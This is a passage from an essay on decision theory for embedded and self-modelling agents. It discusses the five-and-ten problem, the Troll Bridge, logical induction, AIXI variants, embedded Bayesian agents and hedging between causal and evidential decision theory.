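Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, since finding a proof can only make it take the $5. A fairer agent would look for a proof of what each bill yields and then take the better bill. If it looked for short proofs first, it would quickly prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If the world were harder to predict, the proofs of the real payoffs would get longer, while the spurious ones hardly would.

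*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the fairer agent can end up taking the $5 if it knows the order of its own search. Suppose the first value it checks for the $10 bill is $0, and the first it checks for the $5 bill is $5. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove anything about what would happen if it did. It would therefore prove that the $10 bill yields $0, record that value, and take the $5. So if it can prove that it won't take the $10, it won't, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

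Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to add a rule, which others call playing chicken with the universe. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act immediately. A proof that it won't take the $10 would now make it take the $10. If only true sentences are provable in PA, no such proof exists, and the agent goes on to evaluate both bills correctly. (Garrabrant's rule of taking any option whose probability falls below epsilon is a relative of this one.)

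For the agents he models, Benson-Tilsen proves that playing chicken, or ordering the search to have the same effect, is the only search strategy that guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs. He isn't happy with this strategy, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the strategy.

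### Conditional oracles

An agent that follows EDT and never looks for proofs has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the value of taking the $10 is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. If the agent then assigns a low value to taking the $10, it takes the $5, which makes its belief correct.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a post by Jessica Taylor, starts from the observation that this state is extremely unstable. If the agent gives taking the $10 any probability above zero, it values the bill correctly. Taylor's agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities. The agent asks whether it is more likely to do well given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5. The right answer depends on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the answer, so the oracle's answers must be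 consistent with the behaviour they produce.

That requirement alone would still allow the agent to be certain of taking the $5. Taylor therefore also requires the answers to be the limit of answers that would be correct in nearby cases where every possible oracle has some probability. In those cases the agent has some chance of taking either bill, and the $10 is always better. The $10 is therefore better in the limit too, even though the agent's chance of taking the $5 falls to zero there. Taylor proves that a suitable set of answers always exists and that the agent takes the $10 under every such set. Game theorists use a similar idea, called trembling-hand equilibrium, in which a player's strategy must still make sense if everyone has a tiny chance of making a mistake.

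Taylor pointed out some of the method's limits in the discussion of the post. To handle more than two options, Taylor had split the agent into parts that choose in turn. If the first part can either end the game with 0 or hand over to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1, the agent may settle on 1/2. This is because, in the nearby cases, the first part may be more likely to choose 0 if the second would choose 1. The second part therefore avoids 1, even though the first part never chooses 0 in the limit. Taylor called this an irrational threat that matters despite having probability zero.

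Conditional oracles wouldn't help the agent at the fork either. The agent's chance of a fault is small but fixed, so going left remains a consistent answer as the chance of a deliberate right turn shrinks towards zero. Taylor's approach works for the two bills because taking the other bill, though very unlikely, wouldn't suggest anything bad about the agent. Taylor left open whether a version of the Troll Bridge problem would defeat the approach.

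### The Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a river, and a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Sam Eisenstat worked out the mathematics, and Demski presented the problem in this form. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying on the bank is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it collapses is worth −10.

In the simplest version, the agent crosses only if it can prove in PA that crossing is worth 10. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. (In an inconsistent system one can prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea.) The agent reasons:

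1. Suppose I cross. Then I have found a proof that crossing is worth 10.
2. What a program does can be checked by running it, so it is also provable that I cross. Together these give a proof that I get 10.
3. I get 10 for crossing only if PA is consistent. So there is a proof in PA that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the troll destroys the bridge.

The agent has now proved that crossing is worth −10. If PA is consistent, it will not also find a proof that crossing is worth 10, so it stays on the bank. In Eisenstat's original example, from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a risky act is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and a safe act is worth 5. There is no troll, but the agent takes the safe act for much the same reason.

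One can defend this agent's choice to stay, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Its reason is stranger, because it is *certain* that the bridge would collapse, when it seems that it should only be unsure.

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 only to what it can disprove. It values acts as EDT does and stays on the bank in a tie. It also plays chicken, so if it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses at once. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason, which can't happen if the agent's logic is consistent. The agent is 99.99% sure that its logic is consistent. If it weighed the risk in the ordinary way, it would value crossing at 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × (−10), or 9.998.

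Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can now prove Q:

1. Suppose Q is provable. Then the agent gives Q a probability of 1.
2. Unless it gives crossing a probability of 0, it therefore values crossing at −10, which is worse than staying on the bank.
3. So the agent will not cross because crossing looks better. If it crosses at all, it must be playing chicken.
4. In that case the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. So Q is true.
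5. This shows that if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent values crossing at −10 and stays where it is. The proof works for a loss of any size. If the agent lost only a millionth of a unit when the bridge collapsed, it would still give up an almost certain 10 to avoid that loss.

The proof leaves the agent 99.99% sure that its logic is consistent. But the agent now thinks that it would cross only if its logic had failed, so its confidence doesn't raise the value it assigns to crossing. The agent at the fork needed only to think a deliberate right turn more probable. No such change would help here, because the proof rules out the possibility that the agent crosses for a good reason. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) puts it, the agent would stay put "regardless of their priors".

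The agent only has to find and accept this one short proof for this to happen, so it need not be logically omniscient. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, then find the proof and never cross again. Random exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count a random crossing as a bad reason, and a similar proof then works.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

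Some people think the agent is right. Someone who knew its program could correctly infer that if it ever crossed, its logic must have failed. The agent is reasoning accurately about the kind of agent it is, and it can hardly ignore what it has proved.

But the onlooker's inference is correct only because the agent refuses to cross when its logic is working. The agent is still deciding whether to refuse, and it treats the result of that decision as a reason to refuse. A chess player who did the same might reject a strong sacrifice because only a drunk would play it, even if she had no other reason to think the move was bad. The case for refusing is fairly good if the agent can act only on proofs. It is much weaker if the agent can weigh a small risk, and refusing is hard to defend when the loss is a millionth of a unit.

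Another response is that the problem demands too much. A troll that punishes agents for their reasons can make any agent look foolish by declaring its reasons bad. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later post, Demski agrees that some versions are unfair. A simple learning agent that doesn't reason logically might face a troll that punishes only experiments. If the agent starts out optimistic about crossing, it crosses every time and does well. If it starts out pessimistic, it never learns that crossing is safe, but that is bad luck with its starting beliefs. The troll could also punish any crossing that a record of safe crossings doesn't justify. No agent could then build up such a record, so staying on the bank would be sensible.

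Demski thinks the original problem is different because the agent fails whatever it believed at the start, even though it seems it could cross safely. The chicken rule gives the troll something to punish, but dropping the rule isn't enough to solve the problem, because the agent would then be open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

### The wrong kind of "if"

According to Eisenstat, the agent goes wrong by reasoning backwards. It supposes that it crosses, infers that its search for a proof must have succeeded, and from that infers that PA is inconsistent. But the search causes the agent to cross, so the agent is reasoning from effect to cause. That inference is valid, but someone who asks what would happen if she crossed wants to know the effects of crossing. Pearl's method of deleting arrows from a causal graph blocks such inferences, but Eisenstat notes that we have no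 good equivalent for logic.

Such an equivalent would have to handle impossible suppositions. If a program's code guarantees that it takes the $5, then "the program takes the $10" is logically impossible, like "0 = 1", and ordinary logic lets us infer anything from it. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles and argues that decision theory needs an account of them.

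Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that if "act *a* leads to result *r*" has a much shorter proof than "act *a* leads to something else", then *a* would really lead to *r*. Eisenstat devised his example as a counterexample to this. If the agent can search only for proofs up to some length, there is a short proof that the risky act pays 0. Any proof that it pays 10 must be too long for the agent to find, because otherwise the agent would take the risky act. The conjecture therefore wrongly favours the answer that the risky act would pay 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version based on a measure of distance between statements, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

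Another option is to weaken the agent's logic until Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) observes that the theorem follows from three standard rules once sentences can refer to themselves: whatever has been proved is provable, provability passes from premises to conclusions, and whatever is provable can be proved to be provable. Many standard models of knowledge and belief include such rules and become inconsistent when agents can reflect on themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. Demski finds it worryingly unprincipled to answer the Troll Bridge by loosening the agent's respect for logic, because an agent that later reasoned more strictly would make better inferences but worse decisions.

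An agent could also try to stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, much as Alexander refuses to follow arguments about ancient history. But the proof is short, and the agent may find it before it has a reason to stop. The agent would also need a way to tell harmful lines of thought from useful ones without following them.

### Keeping one's own estimates

Demski proposes that the agent keep two sets of estimates. One set contains ordinary conditional expectations, which must agree with whatever the agent can prove. The other contains its estimates of what would follow from each act, which it learns from experience and uses to choose. Suppose the second set puts crossing at 10 and staying at 0. If Q were provable, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the estimate the agent acts on could remain at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked better,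 which is a good reason, so the bridge would stand. The proof of Q therefore fails at the step from "Q is provable" to "the agent crosses only if it is playing chicken", and Löb's theorem can't be applied to prove Q.

Without that proof, the conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The causal and conditional estimates differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false. This matters to Demski because the betting argument against CDT applies to an agent whose causal and conditional estimates actually differ.

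An agent that would cross the bridge even after proving its estimate wrong never finds such a proof, because its willingness to cross prevents one from existing. The design is therefore less perverse than it may seem. The troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever the two sets of estimates disagreed. Demski answers that it would then be punishing every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, while agents that do follow EDT refuse to cross anyway. Since no agent could then cross safely, refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake that needs explaining.

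Explaining where the second set of estimates comes from is harder. If the agent may believe almost anything about acts it doesn't perform, some of its errors will never be corrected. Demski describes a Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the big one. An agent that thinks its choice can't affect the contents takes only the big box as an experiment and finds $10. It concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It can't go back and check, so it may believe this forever, even though anyone who takes both boxes gets $1.

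Demski therefore wants rules strict enough to make the two sets of estimates converge as the agent learns, but loose enough that a proof like the one of Q can't determine the second set. At the time of the post, Demski had not managed to build an agent that meets both conditions.

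## Can an idealised reasoner be moved by an argument at all?

The agent at the Troll Bridge starts without a proof and changes its plans when it finds one. A perfect Bayesian reasoner is never in that position, because it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An argument that only draws out those consequences therefore can't change its mind.

### Why nobody can out-argue a perfect Bayesian

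The rules of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, a perfect Bayesian must be just as sure that it is false. So a perfect Bayesian can't be about 10% sure of the claim, as a sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would be.

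The same holds for beliefs about oneself. Someone who knows a computer's program may be unsure what it will print, either because she doesn't know the input or because she hasn't worked out what the program does with it. A perfect Bayesian can be unsure only for the first reason. If Ada were a perfect Bayesian and knew her decision procedure and her situation in full detail, her credence that she will take both boxes would be 0 or 1, unless chance affects her choice. A credence of 99.99% would have to come from doubt about some fact, such as which procedure she has.

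Her friend could still give her new information by arguing with her, because she would observe which argument he chose. That choice might suggest that he has been looking at her bank records. But she would learn as much from being told which argument he had chosen as from hearing him go through it.

There is also a limit on how persuadable a perfect Bayesian can expect to be. Her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the example of Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer must already believe it. Let *q* be the probability that Ada will be at even odds or lower tomorrow about being a two-boxer. Even if she would be certain in every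 other case, her average credence is at most

0.5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.5*q*

For this to be 0.9999, *q* can be no more than 0.0002. So if she is 99.99% sure today, she must think there is at most one chance in 5,000 that she will have lost her confidence by tomorrow. If she expects her friend to persuade her, either she is already less than 99.99% sure or she expects him to mislead her.

### Relaxing logical omniscience

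So only a reasoner with limits can be moved by reasoning alone. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker standard of consistency for such reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person's credences need to respect an implication only once she has discovered it. In 1983 Daniel Garber treated "this theory implies that fact" as a separate claim, which someone can doubt at first and later learn. On this approach, Einstein could gain confidence in his theory by discovering that it implied the oddity in Mercury's orbit. Ada did something similar when she noticed that her friend's premises and her belief about herself could not both be true.

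These proposals explain how a person should respond once she sees that one claim implies another. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, they don't settle what her credences should be before that, when she only suspects the connection. Until that is settled, we can't tell how much a suggestive but incomplete argument should change her credences.

Philosophers often defend the rules of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book. But Ellery Eells observed that a bookmaker can make one against anyone who knows less logic than he does. Suppose the bookmaker has worked out that the digit of π is a 7 and Ada hasn't. If she sells him a $1 bet on it for 10 cents, he is certain to make 90 cents. Only a logically omniscient person is safe from every such bookmaker. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test that a reasoner with limits could pass.

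### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is a test of this kind. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. Each day, the reasoner posts prices for sentences. A price of 30 cents means a credence of 0.3, and anyone may buy or sell at that price a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.
2. A theorem prover works in the background and slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.
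3. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices so far and place orders. They have to be fairly fast, with a computing time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of the day.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. "Possible" here means compatible with the sentences proved so far, as far as simple propositional logic can tell.

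Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the reasoner. A reasoner that no fast trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Their program combines the traders into a single fund, limits each trader's budget, and gives traders further down its list a smaller share. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the fund can never gain more than a dollar in total. No trader can win without limit, because the fund holds a fixed fraction of each trader's bets and would then win without limit too.

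Suitable prices always exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

We can think of a style of argument as a trader that bets on whatever conclusions such arguments reach. If the theorem prover later confirms most of those conclusions, the trader gets richer and its bets have more effect on prices. If the conclusions often turn out false, the trader uses up its budget. The reasoner therefore learns to weight each style of argument roughly according to its record. Ada had to guess how often she would meet a convincing argument for a false conclusion, but a logical inductor can learn this from results if enough of the conclusions are eventually settled.

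### What a logical inductor can learn about itself

A logical inductor's credence in a sentence settles somewhere below 1 if its axioms don't prove the sentence, and somewhere above 0 if they don't disprove it. This property, called non-dogmatism, resembles Cromwell's rule but applies only to the credences the inductor settles on, not to those it has on a given day. On any day, the program that Garrabrant and his co-authors built assigns credences to only a finite list of sentences and counts all the others as zero. Unlike a Bayesian, it can raise a credence from zero later.

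This protection matters for claims about Ada that the axioms leave open, such as which program she is running. It doesn't cover the sentence "this program takes both boxes" if the program finishes running, because the axioms then settle the answer and the reasoner's credence should go to 0 or 1.

A logical inductor can also come to believe theorems before they are proved. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner's credence in the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, however long the proofs are and even though the theorem prover may not reach that theorem until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had proved it. So an argument can move a logical inductor without being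 a complete proof, as long as similar arguments have been reliable.

Third, a logical inductor learns what its own credences are, and it avoids paradox even when a claim is about the credence it will give that same claim. Suppose a friend with a perfect brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true. A logical inductor's credence in such claims settles ever closer to 80%, so close that the inductor can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will find it on. But knowing its own credences doesn't guarantee that it knows how it decides, so it could accurately report that it is 99.99% sure it ranks acts by their effects and still be wrong about how it ranks them.

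It also trusts its later opinions. If it supposes that further thought will make it more than 90% sure of a claim, then on that supposition it is already at least about 90% sure of the claim. The threshold can't be perfectly sharp, because of sentences like the one about the scanner. Given Löb's theorem, this is about as much self-trust as one could hope for. Such a reasoner doesn't need Alexander's policy of ignoring convincing arguments, because it expects that being persuaded of something will be a good guide to whether it is true.

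### No deadline

All these properties hold only eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that its guarantees about speed are poor. They prove that a reasoner that meets the criterion still meets it after someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, because traders can win only a limited amount in that time. So a logical inductor could spend its first billion days certain that it takes both boxes, ignore every argument to the contrary, and still count as a logical inductor.

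The theorem about anticipating proofs concerns infinite lists of claims, but Ada's friend makes one argument about one claim. A logical inductor also only approximately follows the rule that today's credence should match the expected later credence. On any particular day, the error may be much larger than 0.0001, the difference between Ada's credence and certainty.

A logical inductor doesn't decide what to think about, either. If an argument matters for a choice it must make today, the inductor can't spend more time on that argument. It might reach the right opinion long after it has made the choice.

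### The cost of being wrong about oneself

A reasoner that watches its own behaviour can have a firmer guarantee. Suppose it has a list of models of how it decides, gives each a prior probability, and updates these by Bayes' theorem as it observes its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard result to such agents. If the true model has prior probability *w*, the agent's expected total prediction error over its whole life is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. If *w* is one in a million, this limit is about 20 bits.

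The error on each choice is the logarithm of how many times more probable the true model made that choice than the agent did. If the true model was certain of something to which the agent gave a probability of 1/2, the error is one bit, and at 1/4 it is two bits. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The agent's probability for any sequence of choices is an average over all its models, weighted by their priors.
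2. That average is at least *w* times the probability that the true model gives to the sequence.
3. So the true model's probability is never more than 1/*w* times the agent's, and the errors never add up to more than log₂(1/*w*).

Suppose Ada always takes one box but assigns this a probability of only one in a million. She assigns the remaining probability to being a two-boxer who takes one box by mistake 1% of the time. She then faces the boxes repeatedly.

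| Choice | Her credence beforehand that she always takes one box | Her forecast of taking one box this time | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0001% | 1% | 6.64 |
| 2nd | 0.01% | 1% | 6.63 |
| 3rd | 1% | 2% | 5.66 |
| 4th | 50% | 50.5% | 0.99 |
| 5th | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 19.93 bits, and nearly all of them come from the first three choices. Each surprise is evidence against the false model, so she can't go on being surprised. If her prior for the truth were one in 10,000, the total would be 13.3 bits.

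The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. If both models predict two-boxing whenever the stakes are small, and differ only when a million dollars is at stake, Ada could rehearse for years with play money and learn nothing about which model is true. She would still think the first model had a one-in-a-million chance of being right when she faced the real boxes, and most of the remaining error could come at that choice.

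In this setting Ada also learns from her own actions, so the bound doesn't help anyone who wants to persuade her before she acts. And the bound assumes that the truth about her stays fixed while she learns it. Meulemans and colleagues note that what an agent does depends on its prior, so changing the prior may change which self-model is true, as it did for the two agents at the fork.

If the true model isn't on the agent's list, the agent assigns it a prior of zero and the bound is infinite. This is a serious difficulty for agents that try to model themselves.

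### When no hypothesis fits the agent

The best-known theoretical model of a learning agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers a broad class of environments that a computer program could approximate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the actions that would earn the most reward on average. It treats itself as outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. It therefore has no beliefs about its own decision-making for an argument to overturn.

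Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI. It predicts a single stream of alternating actions and percepts by looking for programs that could have produced the whole stream. Each action it takes is therefore evidence about which program is producing the stream, so it reasons roughly as EDT recommends. But joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so none of its hypotheses correctly describes its own behaviour.

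Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint model can fail even in a simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment sends the same digit back. An observer would soon notice the pattern, but the joint model never reliably learns it for at least one sequence of actions, chosen to be as awkward as possible. The probability it gives to the whole series of echoes falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because "the environment echoes me" is one of its hypotheses and always keeps some weight.

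The joint model goes wrong because it weights each hypothesis partly by how well it predicts the agent's acts. A hypothesis that happens to fit the acts gains weight even if it describes the environment badly. An agent that can't explain its own choices may therefore end up with wrong beliefs about their effects.

A small repair removes this failure. The probabilities in the joint model can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them at every step to add up to 1, it eventually learns any environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever acts it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that do involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the awkward acts itself. If it wouldn't, the original version might work well in practice.

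### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Another solution is to give the agent a list of hypotheses that includes the truth about itself. Simply adding its present way of deciding to the list doesn't work, because the addition changes the agent's beliefs. That may change how it decides, and the new way of deciding may not be on the list either.

Reflective oracles avoid this regress. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device, related to Taylor's conditional oracles, that answers questions such as "Is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?" about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. In that case the oracle can answer at random, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that such oracles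 exist. A version of AIXI that uses one is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but point out that the agent still has unlimited time to compute.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses its beliefs about itself when it plans. It assigns a probability to each way of deciding that it might have. It evaluates each act on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as it predicts, and takes the best one. Suppose it is sure that it follows a poor default, but sees that a different act would be better today even if it returns to the default tomorrow. It takes the better act and then updates its model of itself, so it expects to choose better in future and plans accordingly. As with the follower of CDT at the fork, its behaviour changes before its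 belief about itself does.

This doesn't work if today's act is worthwhile only when tomorrow's is unusual too. Suppose an agent loses 1 by setting out on a path today and gains 10 tomorrow if it keeps going, but is 99.99% sure that it would turn back. Setting out is then worth −1 + 0.0001 × 10 = −0.999, so the agent stays at home and never finds out that it would have kept going. If it instead plans two days ahead, it works out that continuing would be best tomorrow and assumes that it will do so, which makes setting out worth −1 + 10 = 9. Its belief about its own weakness then matters only for days after the plan ends.

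Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI, but only under certain assumptions. One is that its forecasts of its own behaviour don't become much worse after an unusual act than after a usual one. Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for the most general kind of prior. They don't need it if the agent plans further and further ahead over time.

### Agents that learn about themselves and the world together

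Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment, so it doesn't treat its own acts as evidence about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses each describe the agent and its surroundings together. Like joint AIXI, such an agent treats its own acts as evidence and chooses as EDT recommends. They use reflective oracles, and a related device of their own, to ensure that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. They also require the agent to give every act a nonzero probability, so that it never divides by zero. Under these conditions, they prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, become accurate.

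One of their examples shows how this can change a default. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent knows they are identical. Each thinks the other is either an exact copy or an independent agent whose way of playing comes from the same range of possibilities. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be a copy.

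Suppose each starts out 10% sure that they are copies. Each also thinks that any agent has a 5% chance of being a permanent defector, and that the chance that any other agent has defected in every round so far halves with each round. Both defect at first, and each matching choice raises their credence that they are copies, from 10% to 17%, 28%, 40% and then 50.4% after the fourth round. Both cooperate from the fifth round on. Their decision procedure has not changed, but they have concluded from four rounds of nothing but defection that they are probably playing against themselves.

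Now suppose that each agent is 99.99% sure that it will always defect, and would expect the same of an independent opponent. Each then expects their choices to match whether or not the other is a copy, so a matching round gives it almost no evidence that the other is one. If each starts out 10% sure that the other is a copy, its confidence never reaches 10.01%, and both defect for ever. To avoid this, they would have to start out about 50% sure that they were copies. Their confidence that they will defect therefore prevents them from recognising the evidence that would change their minds.

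### Acts never taken

Meulemans and colleagues call the state these agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Permanent defection and permanent cooperation are both equilibria of this kind.

Reaching this state doesn't correct an agent's beliefs about acts it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if rewards are among the things an agent has to learn, any fixed behaviour, however bad, can be part of such an equilibrium. The agent only has to believe that doing anything else would be disastrous. An agent that always goes left because it believes a right turn means ruin, for example, will never turn right and find out that it is wrong.

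The mistakes matter less when players have less to learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied ordinary Bayesian players in a repeated game who know their own payoffs and see every move. Their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, even though the players may still be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes. This guarantee is lost when players have to learn their payoffs. For embedded agents it is weaker even in repeated games, because some of their equilibria depend on the agents disagreeing about what an unusual move would show.

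An agent with a broad enough prior will sometimes try an act because it expects to learn something useful. But if it is sure enough that the act would be catastrophic, the information won't seem worth the risk. Random exploration would force it to find out, but that is dangerous. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how best to adapt these exploration methods to agents whose acts are also evidence about the world.

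An argument can concern an act that nobody has performed, but an embedded Bayesian agent treats hearing it as one more observation. The argument can persuade the agent that the right-hand path is safe only if the agent already thinks it would be more likely to hear such an argument if the path were safe. A logical inductor can also learn which kinds of argument to trust, but it learns this from bets that are eventually settled. If an agent always goes left, a trader who correctly bets that going right would yield 10 never collects on the bet. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether a logical inductor's beliefs about impossible suppositions would be any good.

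## Can an argument move an agent from one decision theory to another?

Ada's friend has so far argued about Ada. He could instead try to persuade her that EDT is right and CDT is wrong. Suppose she is 99.99% sure of CDT and gives the remaining 0.01% to EDT. To make her think EDT is more likely than CDT, he would need arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 9,999, but a ratio of little more than ten may be enough to get her to leave the $1,000 behind.

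### Hedging between theories

Since Ada isn't certain which theory is right, she could hedge. She would weigh each theory's advice by her credence in the theory and by how much is at stake according to it. With a 99% predictor, EDT puts one box ahead by $979,000 and CDT puts both boxes ahead by $1,000. If *e* is her credence in EDT, hedging favours one box when

979,000 × *e* > 1,000 × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *e* > 1/980, or about 0.102%.

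With *e* at 0.01%, the weighted advantage of taking one box is about $98, and that of taking both is about $1,000, so she takes both. One argument with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises *e* to about 0.18%, and the figures become $1,759 and $998. She now takes one box, although she is still 99.8% sure that taking both is rational. Changing her mind about the theory would take four such arguments.

How far her credence has to move depends on the prize the opaque box may hold. In the table, that prize varies and the transparent box always holds $1,000.

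| Possible prize in the opaque box | Credence in EDT that tips the choice |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 51% |
| $10,000 | 10.2% |
| $100,000 | 1.02% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.102% |
| $11,000,000 | 0.009% |

When $2,000 is at stake, Ada's friend has to win the argument outright to get her to take one box, but she would do so for $11 million without hearing any argument.

In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) argues that accounting for uncertainty about which decision theory is right explains intuitions that otherwise seem to conflict. In one of his cases, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost certain that he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die. CDT holds his near-certainty about himself fixed and recommends pressing. EDT treats pressing as evidence that he is about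 to kill himself, so it recommends against it. The intuitive answer here matches EDT's, but it matches CDT's in the smoking lesion case, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer and smoking itself is harmless. If people hedge between the two theories, the stakes may explain the difference, since Paul would be risking his life and the smoker would only be giving up a pleasure.

Hedging between decision theories is hard to object to when one of them is indifferent between the available acts. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty. CDT is indifferent between the two acts, while EDT favours one box by $980,000, so someone with only 10% credence in EDT should surely take one box. If the transparent box holds $980,000 instead, EDT is indifferent and CDT favours both boxes by $980,000. Even someone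 who is 90% sure of EDT should then take both, and neither theory alone gives both of these answers.

They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that sets out the correct decision theory so clearly that every reader agrees. The book costs $5, and several lives depend on the agent's choice of boxes. CDT ranks buying the book and taking both boxes below just taking both, and EDT ranks buying it and taking one box below just taking one. An agent that never hedges therefore has no reason to seek out an argument that might change its mind, however little it costs, even though refusing to pay $5 here seems reckless.

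### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* considers an altruist whose boxes hold doses of a lifesaving cure. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives in expectation according to EDT, while two-boxing saves one more according to CDT. An altruist with 1% credence in EDT should still take both boxes, because the 8.8-life advantage would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to change the choice.

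But the universe probably contains many other people who reason as she does and face similar choices. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, so their patients count in EDT's calculation. Her choice has no effect on theirs, so CDT's stakes stay the same. If her one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough to favor one-boxing. For someone as sure of CDT as Ada, it would take about 113,500. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. In an infinite universe, on at least one leading account of how to compare infinite amounts of value, any credence in EDT above zero would be enough.

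The wager works only on someone who cares about those strangers' patients. If Ada wants money for herself, it doesn't matter to her that distant one-boxers are getting rich.

### Can the stakes be compared?

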